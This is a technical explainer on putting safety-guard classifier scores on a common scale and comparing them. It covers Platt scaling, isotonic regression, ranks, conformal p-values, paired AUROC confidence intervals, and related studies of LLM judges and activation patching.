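*Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025) compares using the average of a model's judgment distribution with using its most likely answer. Four models had to identify the better of two chatbot responses, and the average did better in 92 of 120 comparisons. When Llama-3.1-8B graded each response separately without reasoning, its most likely grades tied on 35% of the pairs in one benchmark. The average grade picked the better response in 69% of those tied pairs, so using only the most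 likely grade had discarded useful information.

Having the model reason before it grades removes much of this benefit. With grades rescaled from 0 to 1, reasoning reduced the typical spread of GPT-4o's distribution from 0.103 to 0.039. For Llama-3.1-8B, it lowered the accuracy of the average grade from 79.3% to 72.7%. Reasoning did help smaller models when they had to compare two responses directly. One of them, Prometheus-2-7B, was 75.4% accurate on the second benchmark with reasoning and 33.4% accurate without it.

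A finer scale doesn't always prevent ties. On a scale of 1 to 99, GPT-4o's most likely grades tied slightly more often than on the 9-point scale (20% against 17%), probably because its grades clustered on a few round numbers. This scale also has far more grades than the 20 tokens an API may return.

Asking a model to state its confidence has the same weakness. Chegini and colleagues had QwQ-32B give a number from 0 to 100 along with its verdict. Without reasoning, these numbers ranked texts much as the label probabilities did, with an average rank correlation above 0.8. But strict recall was only 10.0% with the stated numbers, compared with 30.6% with the label probabilities, and recall with the stated numbers was zero on five of the nine datasets.

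## How can scores from different models be put on one scale?

We convert each model's margins into a quantity that means the same thing for all models, such as the probability that a text is unsafe or the share of harmless texts that score at least as high. Each model needs its own conversion, fitted on data.

Putting scores on one scale matters when an operator replaces a model but keeps the old threshold, passes hard cases from a small model to a large one, or averages scores from several models. An operator who uses one guard with its own threshold can skip this step.

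### Three ways to go wrong

Suppose a service uses guard A with a threshold of 5.2, which catches 64% of unsafe texts and blocks 5% of harmless ones. If the developers switch to guard B and keep the threshold, the service catches only 5.5% of unsafe texts, although B separates the two classes just as well. B needs a threshold of 1.3 to match A's results.

In a cascade, a small model answers the cases it is confident about and a large model answers the rest. *I Know What I Don't Know* (Rabanser, Rauschmayr and colleagues, 2025) uses a common rule for classifiers, which keeps the small model's answer if its highest class probability reaches a threshold. In the paper's example, the small model uses 20% as much compute as the large model. If guard A is the small model and sends every text with a margin between −4 and 4 to the large model, it sends 24% of a balanced set, and the cascade uses 0.44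 times as much compute as the large model alone. With the same limits, guard B would send 84% of the texts, and the cascade would use 1.04 times as much. Limits of −1 and 1 would reduce B's share to 24%.

Rescaling the small model's margins fixes the limits but can't improve the choice of which texts to pass on. Rabanser and colleagues try to improve that choice by fine-tuning the small model. Their loss rewards confidence in correct predictions and pushes wrong predictions towards equal probabilities for all classes.

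Averaging uncalibrated margins from different models can give the wrong verdict. Suppose guard A gives a text a margin of −6 and guard B gives it +3. The average is −1.5, so the pair allows the text. But suppose A's margins are four times the correct log-odds, while B's are correct. Dividing A's margin by four gives −1.5, and averaging that with B's +3 gives +0.75, so the pair should block the text.

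Converting the raw margins to probabilities before averaging doesn't help. A's q is 0.002 and B's is 0.953, so the average is 0.478 and the pair still allows the text. With calibrated margins, the probabilities are 0.182 and 0.953, so the average is 0.567 and the pair blocks it.

Averaging raw margins also separates the classes less well than averaging calibrated margins. If the two guards' scores are independent within each class, the AUROC is 0.957 for the raw average and 0.977 for the calibrated average. Each guard alone has an AUROC of 0.921, so raw averaging still helps, but it gives A too much influence.

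### Platt scaling

Platt scaling, which John Platt introduced in 1999 for support vector machines, replaces the margin with

a · m + b

and calculates the probability as 1 / (1 + exp(−(a · m + b))). *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (2026) and many other works write the formula with the opposite signs, so their first parameter is normally negative.

Fitting a temperature is the special case of Platt scaling with a = 1 / T and b = 0. Platt scaling also minimises log loss on labelled texts from outside the training data, but it fits both a and b, which makes it a logistic regression with the margin as its only input. Unlike a temperature, it can remove an offset. If all of guard A's margins were 4 higher, the correct values would be a = 0.25 and b = −1, which turn a margin of 4 into 0.

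The Platt scaling formula is exact if the margins are normally distributed with the same spread in both classes. If the spreads differ, the true log-odds follow a curve that a straight line can't match. The survey *Classifier Calibration* (2021) includes a neural network whose calibration got worse in several regions after Platt scaling.

The formula should be fitted to m, not q. *Using Platt's scaling for calibration after undersampling* (2024) proves that when the input is a predicted probability, the method can't properly calibrate even a perfect model trained on undersampled data, meaning data from which developers removed part of the larger class. If they kept one harmless text in ten, a perfect model's margins all rise by ln 10, or about 2.3. Platt scaling on m corrects this with a = 1 and b = −2.3, but no straight-line function of q has the same effect.

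As with a temperature, the fit fails if the guard makes no mistakes on the labelled texts, because *a* then grows without limit. Platt keeps *a* finite by softening the labels, as *Probability Calibration Trees* (2018) describes. With N₁ unsafe texts and N₀ harmless ones, the targets change from 1 and 0 to (N₁ + 1) / (N₁ + 2) and 1 / (N₀ + 2). For 50 texts of each kind, they are 0.981 and 0.019.

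### Isotonic regression

Isotonic regression assumes only that the probability never falls as the margin rises. It finds the non-decreasing step function with the smallest squared error on the labelled texts. The usual algorithm, pool-adjacent-violators, lists the texts' labels (1 for unsafe, 0 for harmless) in order of increasing margin, then averages neighbouring values that are in the wrong order until none remain.

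Take the seven texts used earlier to count pairs. In order of margin, their values change as follows:

| Margin | −5 | −4 | −2 | −1 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| After pooling 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| After pooling −1, 2 and 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1 |

The fitted function maps margins of −1 and 3 to the same value. The AUROC on these seven texts rises from 0.83 to 0.92, but only because the algorithm used their labels to choose which texts to tie, so the increase is not evidence of how well the function would rank new texts.

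The values of 0 and 1 are a bigger problem for averaging. A probability of 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so one guard with a fitted value of 0 would make the average minus infinity, however many other guards had finite scores. Limiting the probabilities to a range such as 0.01 to 0.99 prevents this, though the limits are arbitrary.

*Labels in Extremes* (2024) describes isotonic regression as very effective with enough data but prone to overfitting on small samples, where Platt scaling is safer because it has only two parameters. But according to *Calibration Strategies for Robust Causal Estimation* (2025), isotonic regression's calibration guarantees hold for any distribution of the data, while Platt scaling has no such guarantee.

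Beta calibration is more flexible than Platt scaling but has only three parameters. Its calibrated margin is a · ln q − b · ln(1 − q) + c, which reduces to Platt scaling when a = b. With a = 1, b = 0.5 and c = 0, a margin of 6 becomes about 3, while a margin of −6 is almost unchanged. These settings would suit a guard that is overconfident only when it blocks.

### Standardising by mean and standard deviation

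Standardising requires no labels. One runs each guard on the same set of texts and converts its margins to

z = (m − mean) / standard deviation

On a balanced set, both guards' margins have a mean of 0, but the standard deviation is 11.3 for A and 2.83 for B. Dividing each margin by its guard's standard deviation turns A's −6 into −0.53 and B's +3 into +1.06. These average to +0.27, so the pair correctly blocks the text.

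This works because A and B separate the classes equally well. Guard C separates them less well, and its margins have a standard deviation of 17.9. A text with a z of 1 has a 94% chance of being unsafe if the score comes from A, but only a 75% chance if it comes from C. Standardising gives A and C equal influence, although C's scores carry less information.

The standardized score also depends on the mix of texts. If only 10% are unsafe, guard A's mean falls to −6.4 and its standard deviation to 9.3, so a margin of −6 gets a slightly positive score. Zero isn't a natural threshold because it corresponds to the average margin, not a tie between the labels.

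### Ranks against a shared reference set

Another option is to replace each margin with its rank, the share of reference texts that score below it. If all the reference texts are harmless, blocking every text with a rank above 0.95 gives a false-positive rate of about 5%. The thresholds of 5.2 for guard A and 1.3 for guard B have the same rank, so a service that stores its threshold as a rank can switch guards without changing the threshold.

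If the reference set is unlabelled traffic, the threshold controls the share of all texts that the guard blocks. An operator who keeps updating the reference set and always blocks the top 5% will therefore block 5% of texts even on a day when none are unsafe.

Ranks discard the distances between scores. Every text that scores above the whole reference set gets a rank of 1. With 1,000 texts in that set, the threshold for a false-positive rate of 0.1% depends on the one or two highest scores. The same rank can also be stronger evidence that a text is unsafe for one model than for another. If half the texts are unsafe, a text with the median score among harmless texts has a 12% chance of being unsafe according to guard A and a 38% chance according to guard C.

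### Conformal p-values

Conformal p-values turn the rank into a guarantee about false positives. Suppose there are n harmless reference texts, and k of them have a margin at least as large as the new text's. The p-value is

p = (1 + k) / (n + 1)

If 9 of 999 reference texts score at least as high as the new text, p is (9 + 1) / (999 + 1) = 0.01. If the new text is harmless and comes from the same source as the reference texts, it is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, apart from ties. Blocking texts with p ≤ 0.01 therefore blocks such a text at most 1% of the time, whatever the score distribution.

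The 1% is an average over possible reference sets. With any one set of 999 texts, the true rate would typically be between 0.7% and 1.3%. The smallest possible p also depends on the size of the set. With 99 texts it is 0.01, so a limit of 0.001 requires at least 999 texts.

A p-value isn't the probability that a text is harmless, because it doesn't depend on how common unsafe texts are. If 1% of texts were unsafe, only 11% of the texts that guard A blocks at p ≤ 0.05 would be unsafe.

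The average of two guards' p-values isn't a valid p-value, because the guards' scores are related in unknown ways. Twice the average is always valid but conservative. For example, p-values of 0.02 and 0.06 give 0.08. It is usually better to average the guards' calibrated margins and calculate one p-value from the combined score, with reference texts that weren't used for calibration.

| Method | Formula | Data needed | What it preserves | How it fails |
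|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platt scaling | a · m + b | A modest number of labelled texts | Order if a is positive, and relative gaps | The true log-odds follow a curve |
| Isotonic regression | Non-decreasing step function with the least squared error | Many labelled texts | Order, apart from new ties | Overfits small samples and can output exactly 0 or 1 |
| Standardising | (m − mean) / standard deviation | Unlabelled texts | Order and relative gaps | Ignores how well each guard separates the classes; depends on the mix |
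| Rank | Share of reference texts below m | A shared reference set, harmless if the rank is to control false positives | Order, apart from new ties | Loses gaps and is coarse at the top |
| Conformal p-value | (1 + k) / (n + 1) | Harmless texts from the same source as future ones | Order, reversed, apart from new ties | The guarantee lapses if the source changes |

Platt scaling is a sensible default for averaging scores from different guards because it puts them all on the log-odds scale and needs few labels. Ranks and conformal p-values are more direct when one guard replaces another under a fixed limit on false positives, and they don't require a collection of unsafe texts.

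### The normalised logit difference

Interpretability researchers also rescale logit differences in activation patching, which tests whether an internal component of a model matters for a task. They run the model on a clean prompt, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and on a corrupted one, such as "The Colosseum is in". They then run the corrupted prompt again but replace one component's output with its output from the clean run. If the answer moves from "Rome" towards "Paris", that component matters for the task.

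Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, measure the effect as

(patched − corrupted) / (clean − corrupted)

where each term is the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" in that run. If the differences are 4 in the clean run, −4 in the corrupted run and 2 in the patched run, the result is 6 / 8 = 0.75. The patch restored three quarters of the effect.

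Any constant factor or offset cancels, so models with different output scales can be compared. But the result doesn't measure confidence. Differences of 0.4, −0.4 and 0.2 also give 0.75, although that model gives the two cities similar logits.

A small denominator makes the ratio unstable. If the clean and corrupted differences are 0.1 and −0.1, the denominator is 0.2, so a change of 0.125 in the patched difference changes the result by 0.625. That change is only one rounding step for bfloat16 logits between 16 and 32. The code in *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) replaces a denominator of exactly zero with 1, but it leaves a denominator of 0.001 unchanged.

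*A Implies B* (2024) averages the logit differences over many prompts, usually 60, before normalising. Suppose a patch restores 6 of 8 units on one prompt and 0.4 of 0.2 on another. The average of the two ratios is 1.38, but the unstable second prompt barely affects the ratio of the totals, which is 6.4 / 8.2 = 0.78.

A patch can also score well by damaging the model. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, point out that the corrupted run usually strongly favours the wrong answer, so damage that makes the output more uniform raises the logit difference. In the example above, a patch that left the two cities tied would score 0.5, even if the model had lost all information about both. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two answers' logits or log-probabilities separately.

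The choice of corruption also affects the normalised value. In tests of factual recall in GPT-2 XL, Zhang and Nanda found that adding random noise to the subject's token vectors produced peak effects two to five times as high as swapping in a similar subject. Normalised values from two models are therefore comparable only if the researchers corrupted the prompts in the same way.

### The same problem in logistic regression

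Sociologists have debated a related problem since the 1990s. Logistic regression predicts a yes/no outcome from several variables, and each variable's coefficient is the change in the log-odds when that variable rises by one unit. In *Comparing Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, Allison (1999) argued that researchers can't simply compare these coefficients between groups.

His argument treats the outcome as the visible result of a hidden continuous propensity:

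propensity = α₀ + α₁x₁ + α₂x₂ + … + σε

Here the x's are the measured variables, ε is random variation with a fixed spread, and σ sets the size of everything the model leaves out. The outcome is "yes" if the propensity passes a threshold. Nobody observes the propensity, so the data can't determine its unit, and the regression estimates α / σ instead of α. Two groups with the same α but different σ will have different estimated coefficients.

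Allison's example uses data on promotions among 301 male and 177 female biochemists. Each additional published article raised the odds of promotion by about 8% for men and 4% for women. This looks like unequal treatment, but the women's coefficients for all the other variables were smaller too. Allison suggested that women's careers may have varied more in ways the data didn't record, which would increase σ and shrink every coefficient.

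To correct for this, he assumes that at least one variable has the same true effect in both groups and uses the ratio of its coefficients to estimate the ratio of the σ's. When he allowed the σ's to differ, the estimated σ was 26% lower for men than for women, and the effect of articles no longer differed significantly between the two groups.

Mood's *Logistic Regression* (2010) extended the warning to models fitted to the same people. In her artificial data, intelligence and sex both affect who goes to university but are unrelated to each other. The coefficient for intelligence rises from 0.80 to 0.99 when sex is added to the model. Adding a useful variable reduces the unexplained variation, so all the other coefficients grow. In her simulations, leaving out a strong variable lowered another variable's coefficient from 1.00 to 0.61.

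Calibrated margins can therefore differ in size between guards because some guards' scores carry more information. For example, guard A's class means are ±2 after calibration, while guard C's are ±0.5. The analogy with logistic regression is weaker for raw margins, which may be large only because a guard trained for longer. Logistic regression fits its scale to the data, so larger coefficients reflect less unexplained variation.

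Williams (2009), in *Using Heterogeneous Choice Models To Compare Logit and Probit Coefficients Across Groups*, objected that Allison's test for unequal σ's assumes equal true effects and can overstate or understate differences when its assumptions are wrong. Williams proposed a broader family of models with a separate equation for σ, which can then depend on several variables, including continuous ones such as income.

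Others rejected the premise. Buis (2015), in *Logistic regression*, replied to Mood that researchers often can make such comparisons. Kuha and Mills (2017), in *On Group Comparisons with Logistic Regression Models*, argue that unequal σ's matter only when the question is about the hidden propensity, because both groups are already on the same scale when it is about the yes/no outcome itself. Of 84 articles that cited Mood and analysed a yes/no outcome, they judged that at most 17% could be about an underlying continuous quantity.

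Kuha and Mills also criticise remedies like Allison's because different assumptions can fit the data equally well but give very different coefficients. If the hidden quantity matters, they recommend measuring it with several indicators.

Their distinction is useful for guards. Calibrated probabilities from two guards are directly comparable as estimates of whether annotators would label a text unsafe, but rescaling a yes/no margin doesn't make it a measure of how harmful the text is.

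### When the inputs change

Every mapping here depends on the texts used to fit it. Suppose a threshold of 1.3 gives guard B a false-positive rate of 5%. The service then attracts security researchers, whose harmless questions sound more suspicious and raise the mean margin on harmless texts from −2 to −1. The false-positive rate rises to 12.5%, and a conformal guarantee based on the old texts no longer applies. Guard A's margins may shift by a different amount, so the old mapping can stop making the two guards' scores comparable.

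*UniGuard* directly tests whether a cut-off transfers. Its guard model has 0.6 billion parameters and outputs two class scores instead of label tokens. Pham and colleagues chose the confidence cut-off that gave the highest F1 on data like the training data. The guard still had to classify at least 80% of those cases by itself. They then applied this cut-off to three unfamiliar benchmarks. The table shows coverage (the share of cases above the cut-off) and F1 on those cases, both in percent.

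| Benchmark | Coverage without calibration loss | Coverage with it | F1 without it | F1 with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATBench | 34.1 | 73.3 | 87.5 | 75.0 |
| PolicyGuardBench | 41.9 | 78.4 | 79.9 | 67.2 |
| DynaBench | 40.7 | 75.9 | 85.4 | 82.3 |

Without the calibration loss, an operator who planned to send 20% of cases to human reviewers would have had to send 58% to 66%. The version with the loss stayed much closer to 20%. Its F1 was lower, but it decided far more cases, presumably including harder ones. Finding out which version ranks its verdicts better would require comparing them at equal coverage.

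A temperature fitted on training-like data transferred only partly to the three benchmarks. The ECE was 22.4%, 20.7% and 12.3% with the temperature, compared with 26.4%, 38.1% and 25.4% without calibration and 7.9%, 10.0% and 5.9% with the calibration loss. The comparison doesn't perfectly isolate the effect of the temperature, because the uncalibrated and temperature-scaled versions also differ by 2.1 points in F1 on PolicyGuardBench. A temperature can't change verdicts, so these may be separately trained models.

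An operator can notice a fall in coverage without labels by tracking the share of verdicts above the cut-off. The operator can also lower the cut-off until coverage returns to 80% without labels, but needs them to find the error rate among the newly accepted verdicts.

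## How should two models be compared and the result reported?

To compare two models, we run both on the same labelled texts and store every margin. We then report the difference in a measure that suits the intended use, with a confidence interval for that difference. We don't use the average size of the margins, because two models with very different margins can rank texts identically.

### Setting up the test

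Both models need to be tested on the same texts with the same labels. If one model fails on some texts, perhaps because they are too long for it, dropping them from only that model's results leaves the two models with different test sets. It is better to drop those texts for both models and report how many were dropped, or to score each failure as the action the live system would take, such as blocking the text.

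For a fair comparison, each guard model should be tested with its own documented prompt, because a guard usually works best with the prompt format its developers used in training. These prompts may contain different policies. If the test labels treat medical advice as unsafe and one guard's policy doesn't mention it, that guard's errors on medical questions come from its policy. A second run with one shared policy helps to show how much of the difference between the models comes from their policies.

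Published results should include the label tokens, the label's position and the method for combining spellings, because all three affect the margin. Storing margins instead of rounded probabilities avoids ties among the highest scores and lets others compute a different measure.

Temperatures, Platt parameters and thresholds should be fitted on labelled texts outside the test set. Related texts, such as paraphrases of one request, should stay on the same side of the split. Otherwise a threshold may look reliable only because the test set contains close variants of the texts used to choose it. Movahhedrad, Hasani Balyani and Mousavi Davoudi (2026), in *When Does an AUROC Comparison Survive a Change in Population Mix?*, kept together all questions about the same story and all altered versions of the same photograph. They also fixed the groups, the main labels and the direction of each score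 before computing any comparisons.

### Confidence intervals for the difference

Suppose two guards have AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.90 on the same texts, each with a standard error of 0.010. A text that is hard for one guard is often hard for the other, so the two AUROCs tend to be correlated across samples of texts. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard error of the difference is 0.0063 and the 95% interval runs from 0.008 to 0.032, which excludes zero. Treating the results as independent would give a standard error of √(0.010² + 0.010²) = 0.014 and an interval from −0.008 to 0.048, which includes zero.

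The paired bootstrap takes this correlation into account without having to estimate it:

1. Draw texts at random from the test set, with replacement, until the sample is as large as the original.
2. Compute both models' AUROCs on that sample and record the difference.
3. Repeat at least 1,000 times and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

A formula that DeLong, DeLong and Clarke-Pearson published in 1988 gives a similar interval without resampling. For each unsafe text, we find the share of harmless texts that it outscores under each model and subtract one share from the other. For each harmless text, we do the same with the share of unsafe texts that outscore it. If these differences have standard deviations of s₁ over n₁ unsafe texts and s₀ over n₀ harmless ones, then

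standard error = √( s₁² / n₁ + s₀² / n₀ )

With 400 unsafe texts, 600 harmless ones, s₁ = 0.12 and s₀ = 0.10, the standard error is 0.0073. An AUROC difference of 0.02 would then have an interval from 0.006 to 0.034.

DeLong's method applies only to AUROC and, in this form, assumes that the texts are independent. The bootstrap works for any measure and can resample whole groups of related texts. In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) collected 660,480 responses from five models, but to only 258 questions. They resampled questions because resampling individual responses would have treated hundreds of answers to one question as independent evidence and made the intervals too narrow.

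### Which measure answers which question

| Question | Measure | Effect of doubling every margin |
|---|---|---|
| How well does the model rank unsafe texts above harmless ones overall? | AUROC | None |
| How many unsafe texts will it catch if it may block 1% of harmless ones? | Recall at a 1% false-positive rate | None, if the threshold doubles too |
| How good are its probabilities? | Log loss or Brier score | Usually changes |

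A result on one of these measures can't stand in for another. Suppose guards D and E both give harmless texts normally distributed margins with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. On unsafe texts, D's margins have mean 2 and standard deviation 1, while E's have mean 3.16 and standard deviation 2. The AUROC is Φ(2 / √2) = 0.921 for D and Φ(3.16 / √5) = 0.921 for E. But their recall differs greatly at strict thresholds:

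| False-positive rate | Recall of D | Recall of E |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 14% | 51% |
| 1% | 37% | 66% |
| 20% | 88% | 88% |
| 50% | 98% | 94% |

At a false-positive rate of 1%, the threshold is 2.33 for both guards, which is above D's average score for unsafe texts but well below E's. E is therefore much better for a service that must block very few harmless texts. D is better for a first screen that must catch 95% of unsafe texts and send everything it flags to a second check. At that catch rate, D would flag 36% of harmless texts and E would flag 55%.

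Recall at a strict threshold is also harder to measure than AUROC. If a threshold is set to block 1% of the 1,000 harmless texts in a test set, its true false-positive rate will be between about 0.5% and 1.7% for 95% of such test sets. D's true recall would then range from 28% to 45%, even with unlimited unsafe texts. The confidence interval for recall therefore has to include the uncertainty in the threshold. A bootstrap includes it if the threshold is set again in each sample. If the threshold comes from separate data, the results should include the false-positive rate it produced on the test set.

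### Splitting the loss into separation and calibration

Log loss depends on both separation and calibration, so a worse log loss doesn't reveal which of the two is at fault. Brümmer and du Preez (2006) addressed this in speaker recognition, where a system judges whether two recordings come from the same person. In *Application-Independent Evaluation of Speaker Detection*, they treat each score s as a log-likelihood ratio. This is the evidence term in Bayes' rule, without the prior. Applied to a guard, their cost is

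Cllr = ½ · ( average of log₂(1 + exp(−s)) over unsafe texts + average of log₂(1 + exp(s)) over harmless texts )

This is log loss measured in bits, with the two classes weighted equally, regardless of how many texts each has. The loss approaches 0 for perfect scores and is 1 for a system that always outputs s = 0. If a guard's margins include a prior, one subtracts the prior log-odds before computing the loss.

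The separation loss is the lowest Cllr that any non-decreasing rescaling of the scores could reach on the same texts. Isotonic regression finds that rescaling. The calibration loss is the original Cllr minus the separation loss.

The seven texts used earlier to count pairs have margins of 6, 2 and −1 for the unsafe ones and 3, −2, −4 and −5 for the harmless ones. Reading these margins as log-likelihood ratios gives a Cllr of 0.92. As before, isotonic regression pools the texts at −1, 2 and 3 into one group. It contains two thirds of the unsafe texts and one quarter of the harmless ones, so its likelihood ratio is (2/3) / (1/4) = 2.67 and its new score is ln 2.67 = 0.98. The other four texts get infinite scores of the right sign and add nothing to the Cllr. The Cllr falls to 0.39, which is the separation loss. The calibration loss is the decrease in Cllr, which is 0.54 when calculated from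 the unrounded values.

Doubling all seven margins raises the Cllr to 1.60, which is worse than that of the system that always outputs zero. The separation loss is still 0.39, so the whole increase is calibration loss. Platt scaling can often reduce the calibration loss with little computation, but not the separation loss.

On small test sets, isotonic regression overfits, so the separation loss comes out too low and the calibration loss too high.

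### A comparison of 523 image classifiers

*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compared 523 classifiers that sort ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. It took each model's highest softmax probability as its confidence and used AUROC to measure how well that confidence separated the model's right answers from its wrong ones. The AUROC ranged from 0.77 to 0.88 across models, with a median of 0.85.

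Models with a better AUROC tended to have a lower ECE, but the rank correlation was only −0.44 and varied by type of network. It was −0.74 among 33 ResNets but +0.76 among 28 XCiT models, so the XCiT models that ranked their answers better tended to be worse calibrated.

An invented example from the same paper shows how far the measures can disagree. Two models predict whether a share price will rise, fall or stay the same. Model 1 is right 95% of the time and always has a confidence of 0.95. Model 2 is right only 40% of the time, but its confidence is 0.6 whenever it is right and 0.4 whenever it is wrong. Model 1 does better on ECE (0 against 0.40) and log loss (0.23 against 0.93), but model 2 does better on AUROC (1 against 0.5). An investor who may skip trades can follow model 2 only when its confidence is 0.6 and never lose, while one who must act on every prediction should use model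 1.

Recalibration wouldn't reverse the log-loss result. Suppose model 2's confidence became 1 when it was right and 0 when it was wrong, with the remaining probability split equally between the other two outcomes. Its log loss would be 0.6 × ln 2 = 0.42, which is still higher than model 1's, because model 2 is wrong 60% of the time and its confidence in its own answer doesn't show which of the other two outcomes is right.

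When models are compared on how well their confidence separates their own right answers from their wrong ones, each has a different target, because each makes different mistakes. A model can therefore get a higher AUROC by making more mistakes. Suppose a model gives right answers with confidences of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 and a wrong answer with 0.6. Its AUROC is 2/3. If the answer at 0.5 were also wrong, accuracy would fall from 75% to 50%, but the AUROC would rise to 1. Galil and colleagues consider this unlikely in real models, since a changed answer would normally come with a changed confidence. Comparing two guards on how well they detect unsafe text avoids the problem, because whether the text is unsafe doesn't depend on either guard's verdict. If they are compared on how well they detect their own errors, accuracy should be reported alongside the AUROC.

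### Comparing danger recognition in six language models

*Silent Alarm* (Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues, 2026) compares internal scores that have no common scale. Its protocol, JADR (Jacobian Assessment of Danger Recognition), examines a model's hidden states at the end of a prompt, before the model writes anything. For each layer, it estimates which 100 tokens the model is most ready to use later and counts how many are on a fixed list of safety words, such as "illegal" and "dangerous". A prompt's score is the total count over all layers.

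These totals depend on the tokenizer, the word list and the number of layers, which ranged from 27 to 41. Prosvirnin and colleagues therefore chose AUROC. They compared 313 dangerous prompts with 320 harmless ones. The harmless prompts contain alarming words, so a model that reacted only to vocabulary would do badly.

The next table shows the results with 95% intervals. Harmful responses are those to which an automated grader gave a high harm score.

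| Model | AUROC | Average count, dangerous prompts | Average count, harmless prompts | Harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.979 (0.969–0.988) | 487 | 50 | 6.7% |
| Qwen3-4B-SafeRL | 0.976 (0.965–0.985) | 314 | 64 | 34.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.975 (0.965–0.984) | 525 | 99 | 2.2% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.973 (0.961–0.983) | 442 | 72 | 4.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.895 (0.872–0.922) | 220 | 40 | 20.4% |
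| Qwen3-4B with refusals removed | 0.593 (0.544–0.640) | 19 | 19 | 90.4% |

Gemma's average count of safety words on dangerous prompts is two thirds higher than that of the SafeRL model (Qwen3-4B with extra safety training), but the two models have almost the same AUROC. Dividing each model's average on dangerous prompts by its average on harmless ones wouldn't solve the scale problem. Qwen3-1.7B has a slightly higher ratio than Gemma, 5.5 compared with 5.3, although it separates the two kinds of prompt much less well.

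Models with similar AUROCs also behaved very differently. The SafeRL model recognised danger as well as Gemma did, but the grader marked its responses as harmful 15 times as often. Grading errors may explain part of this gap. The SafeRL model was rewarded in training for offering safe alternatives instead of plain refusals, and the grader may have mistaken some of those alternatives for harmful help.

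Prosvirnin and colleagues call Qwen3-8B and Gemma indistinguishable by AUROC because the two models' intervals overlap, but overlap alone is weak evidence of that. Each interval describes one model, and both models received the same prompts, so a paired interval for the difference in AUROC could be narrower. A paired interval would also suit their tests of quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits. The 4-bit version of Qwen3-1.7B had an AUROC 0.041 lower than the original, but they give no interval for the drop.

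Adding a word to the list leaves the AUROC unchanged only if it doesn't reorder dangerous and harmless prompts, so Prosvirnin and colleagues' claim that AUROC is robust to changes in the list also needs qualifying. When they gave more weight to words higher in the list of 100, five models' AUROCs moved by at most 0.007, but the AUROC of the model without refusals rose from 0.593 to 0.635. The fixed list also misses danger that a model represents in other words, and the results are correlations from only two model families. Prosvirnin and colleagues warn that these results don't support a universal cut-off for an acceptable AUROC.

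### When a different mix changes the winner

An earlier example showed that an offset between two languages lowers a guard's AUROC on a mix of them. An offset can also change which of two guards has the higher AUROC. Suppose half of the texts in each language are unsafe. The first guard gives harmless English texts a margin of 0 and unsafe ones 1, and it gives harmless Spanish texts 4 and unsafe ones 5. Its AUROC is 1 in each language but 0.75 on an equal mix.

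Suppose a second guard has an AUROC of 0.80 both within each language and between the two. It scores lower than the first guard in English and in Spanish, but higher on the equal mix and on any other mix where the rarer language makes up more than 28% of the texts.

Movahhedrad and colleagues prove that testing pairs of groups isn't always enough either. If a third language had margins of 8 and 9, the first guard's AUROC would be at least 0.75 on any mix of two languages but 0.67 on an equal mix of all three. A rival guard with an AUROC of 0.71 on every mix would score lower than the first guard on any one or two languages but higher on the equal mix of all three.

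Movahhedrad and colleagues then checked how often such reversals occur in 11,019 real answers from one language model, Stable LM 2 12B, to four sets of questions on general knowledge, reading, maths and trivia. Each answer had a score from each of 35 methods of estimating uncertainty, which makes 595 pairs of methods. They used half of the data to choose the expected winner of each pair and the other half to confirm the result.

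In 239 pairs of methods, one method won on all four tasks in the second half. In 66 of those pairs (28%), the other method won on some mix of the tasks. For example, a method based on the entropy of the token probabilities beat another by at least 0.087 on every task and by 0.151 on an equal mix, but lost to it by 0.123 on the least favourable mix, which was chosen using the first half.

The cause was mostly a difference in scale between tasks. Movahhedrad and colleagues used the first half to replace each score with its approximate rank within its task, and all 66 reversals disappeared. This works only if the system can identify each input's task. It also discards any real information about which tasks produce more errors.

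The reversals also depended on the labels. The first half of the data had 62 such reversals, and 55 held on the second half at the same mixes. Only 13 held under all three definitions of a correct answer that Movahhedrad and colleagues tried. The original labels for one task required an exact match with the reference answer, so they counted some correct answers as wrong. In the entropy example, the loss of 0.123 became a win of 0.216 or 0.307 under the other definitions.

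Reversals were rarer in a second test, which compared four confidence scores for one image classifier on blurred, noisy or otherwise degraded photographs. With the degradations grouped into four families, one score won in every family in 15 of 18 comparisons, and all 15 winners kept their lead under every possible mix. With 15 separate types of degradation, one score won on every type in 14 comparisons. Ten of those winners kept their lead under every mix, one comparison reversed by at least 0.05, and the other three were inconclusive. The four scores may have behaved more alike than the 35 uncertainty methods because they all came from the same classifier's outputs.

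Both tests allowed any mix of languages, including mixes no service would see. For a guard, it is more useful to choose a plausible range before looking at the results, such as 10% to 40% of texts in Spanish, and check whether the winner changes within it. If the system will only rank texts against others in the same language, the relevant measure is the average of the per-language AUROCs, and the mix doesn't matter.

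### Ranking questions is easier than ranking answers

A high AUROC can also come mostly from differences between topics. Zhou and colleagues give an example with two questions and ten responses to each. Nine responses to the first question are right, and all ten have a score of 1. One response to the second is right, and all ten have a score of 0. Over all 20 responses the AUROC is 0.9, because the easier question has the higher scores. Within each question it is 0.5, because right and wrong responses have the same score.

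Zhou and colleagues measured both abilities in five reasoning models on maths and science questions. One of their scores is the gap between the logits of the most likely and 20th most likely tokens, averaged over the whole response, rather than a margin between two labels.

This score ranked right answers above wrong ones within a question with an average AUROC of 0.615. A similar measure for ranking questions by their share of right answers was 0.740, which is 0.125 higher (paired interval 0.083 to 0.168). The within-question AUROC ranged from 0.529 for GPT-OSS-20B, barely better than chance, to 0.674 for Qwen3-8B.

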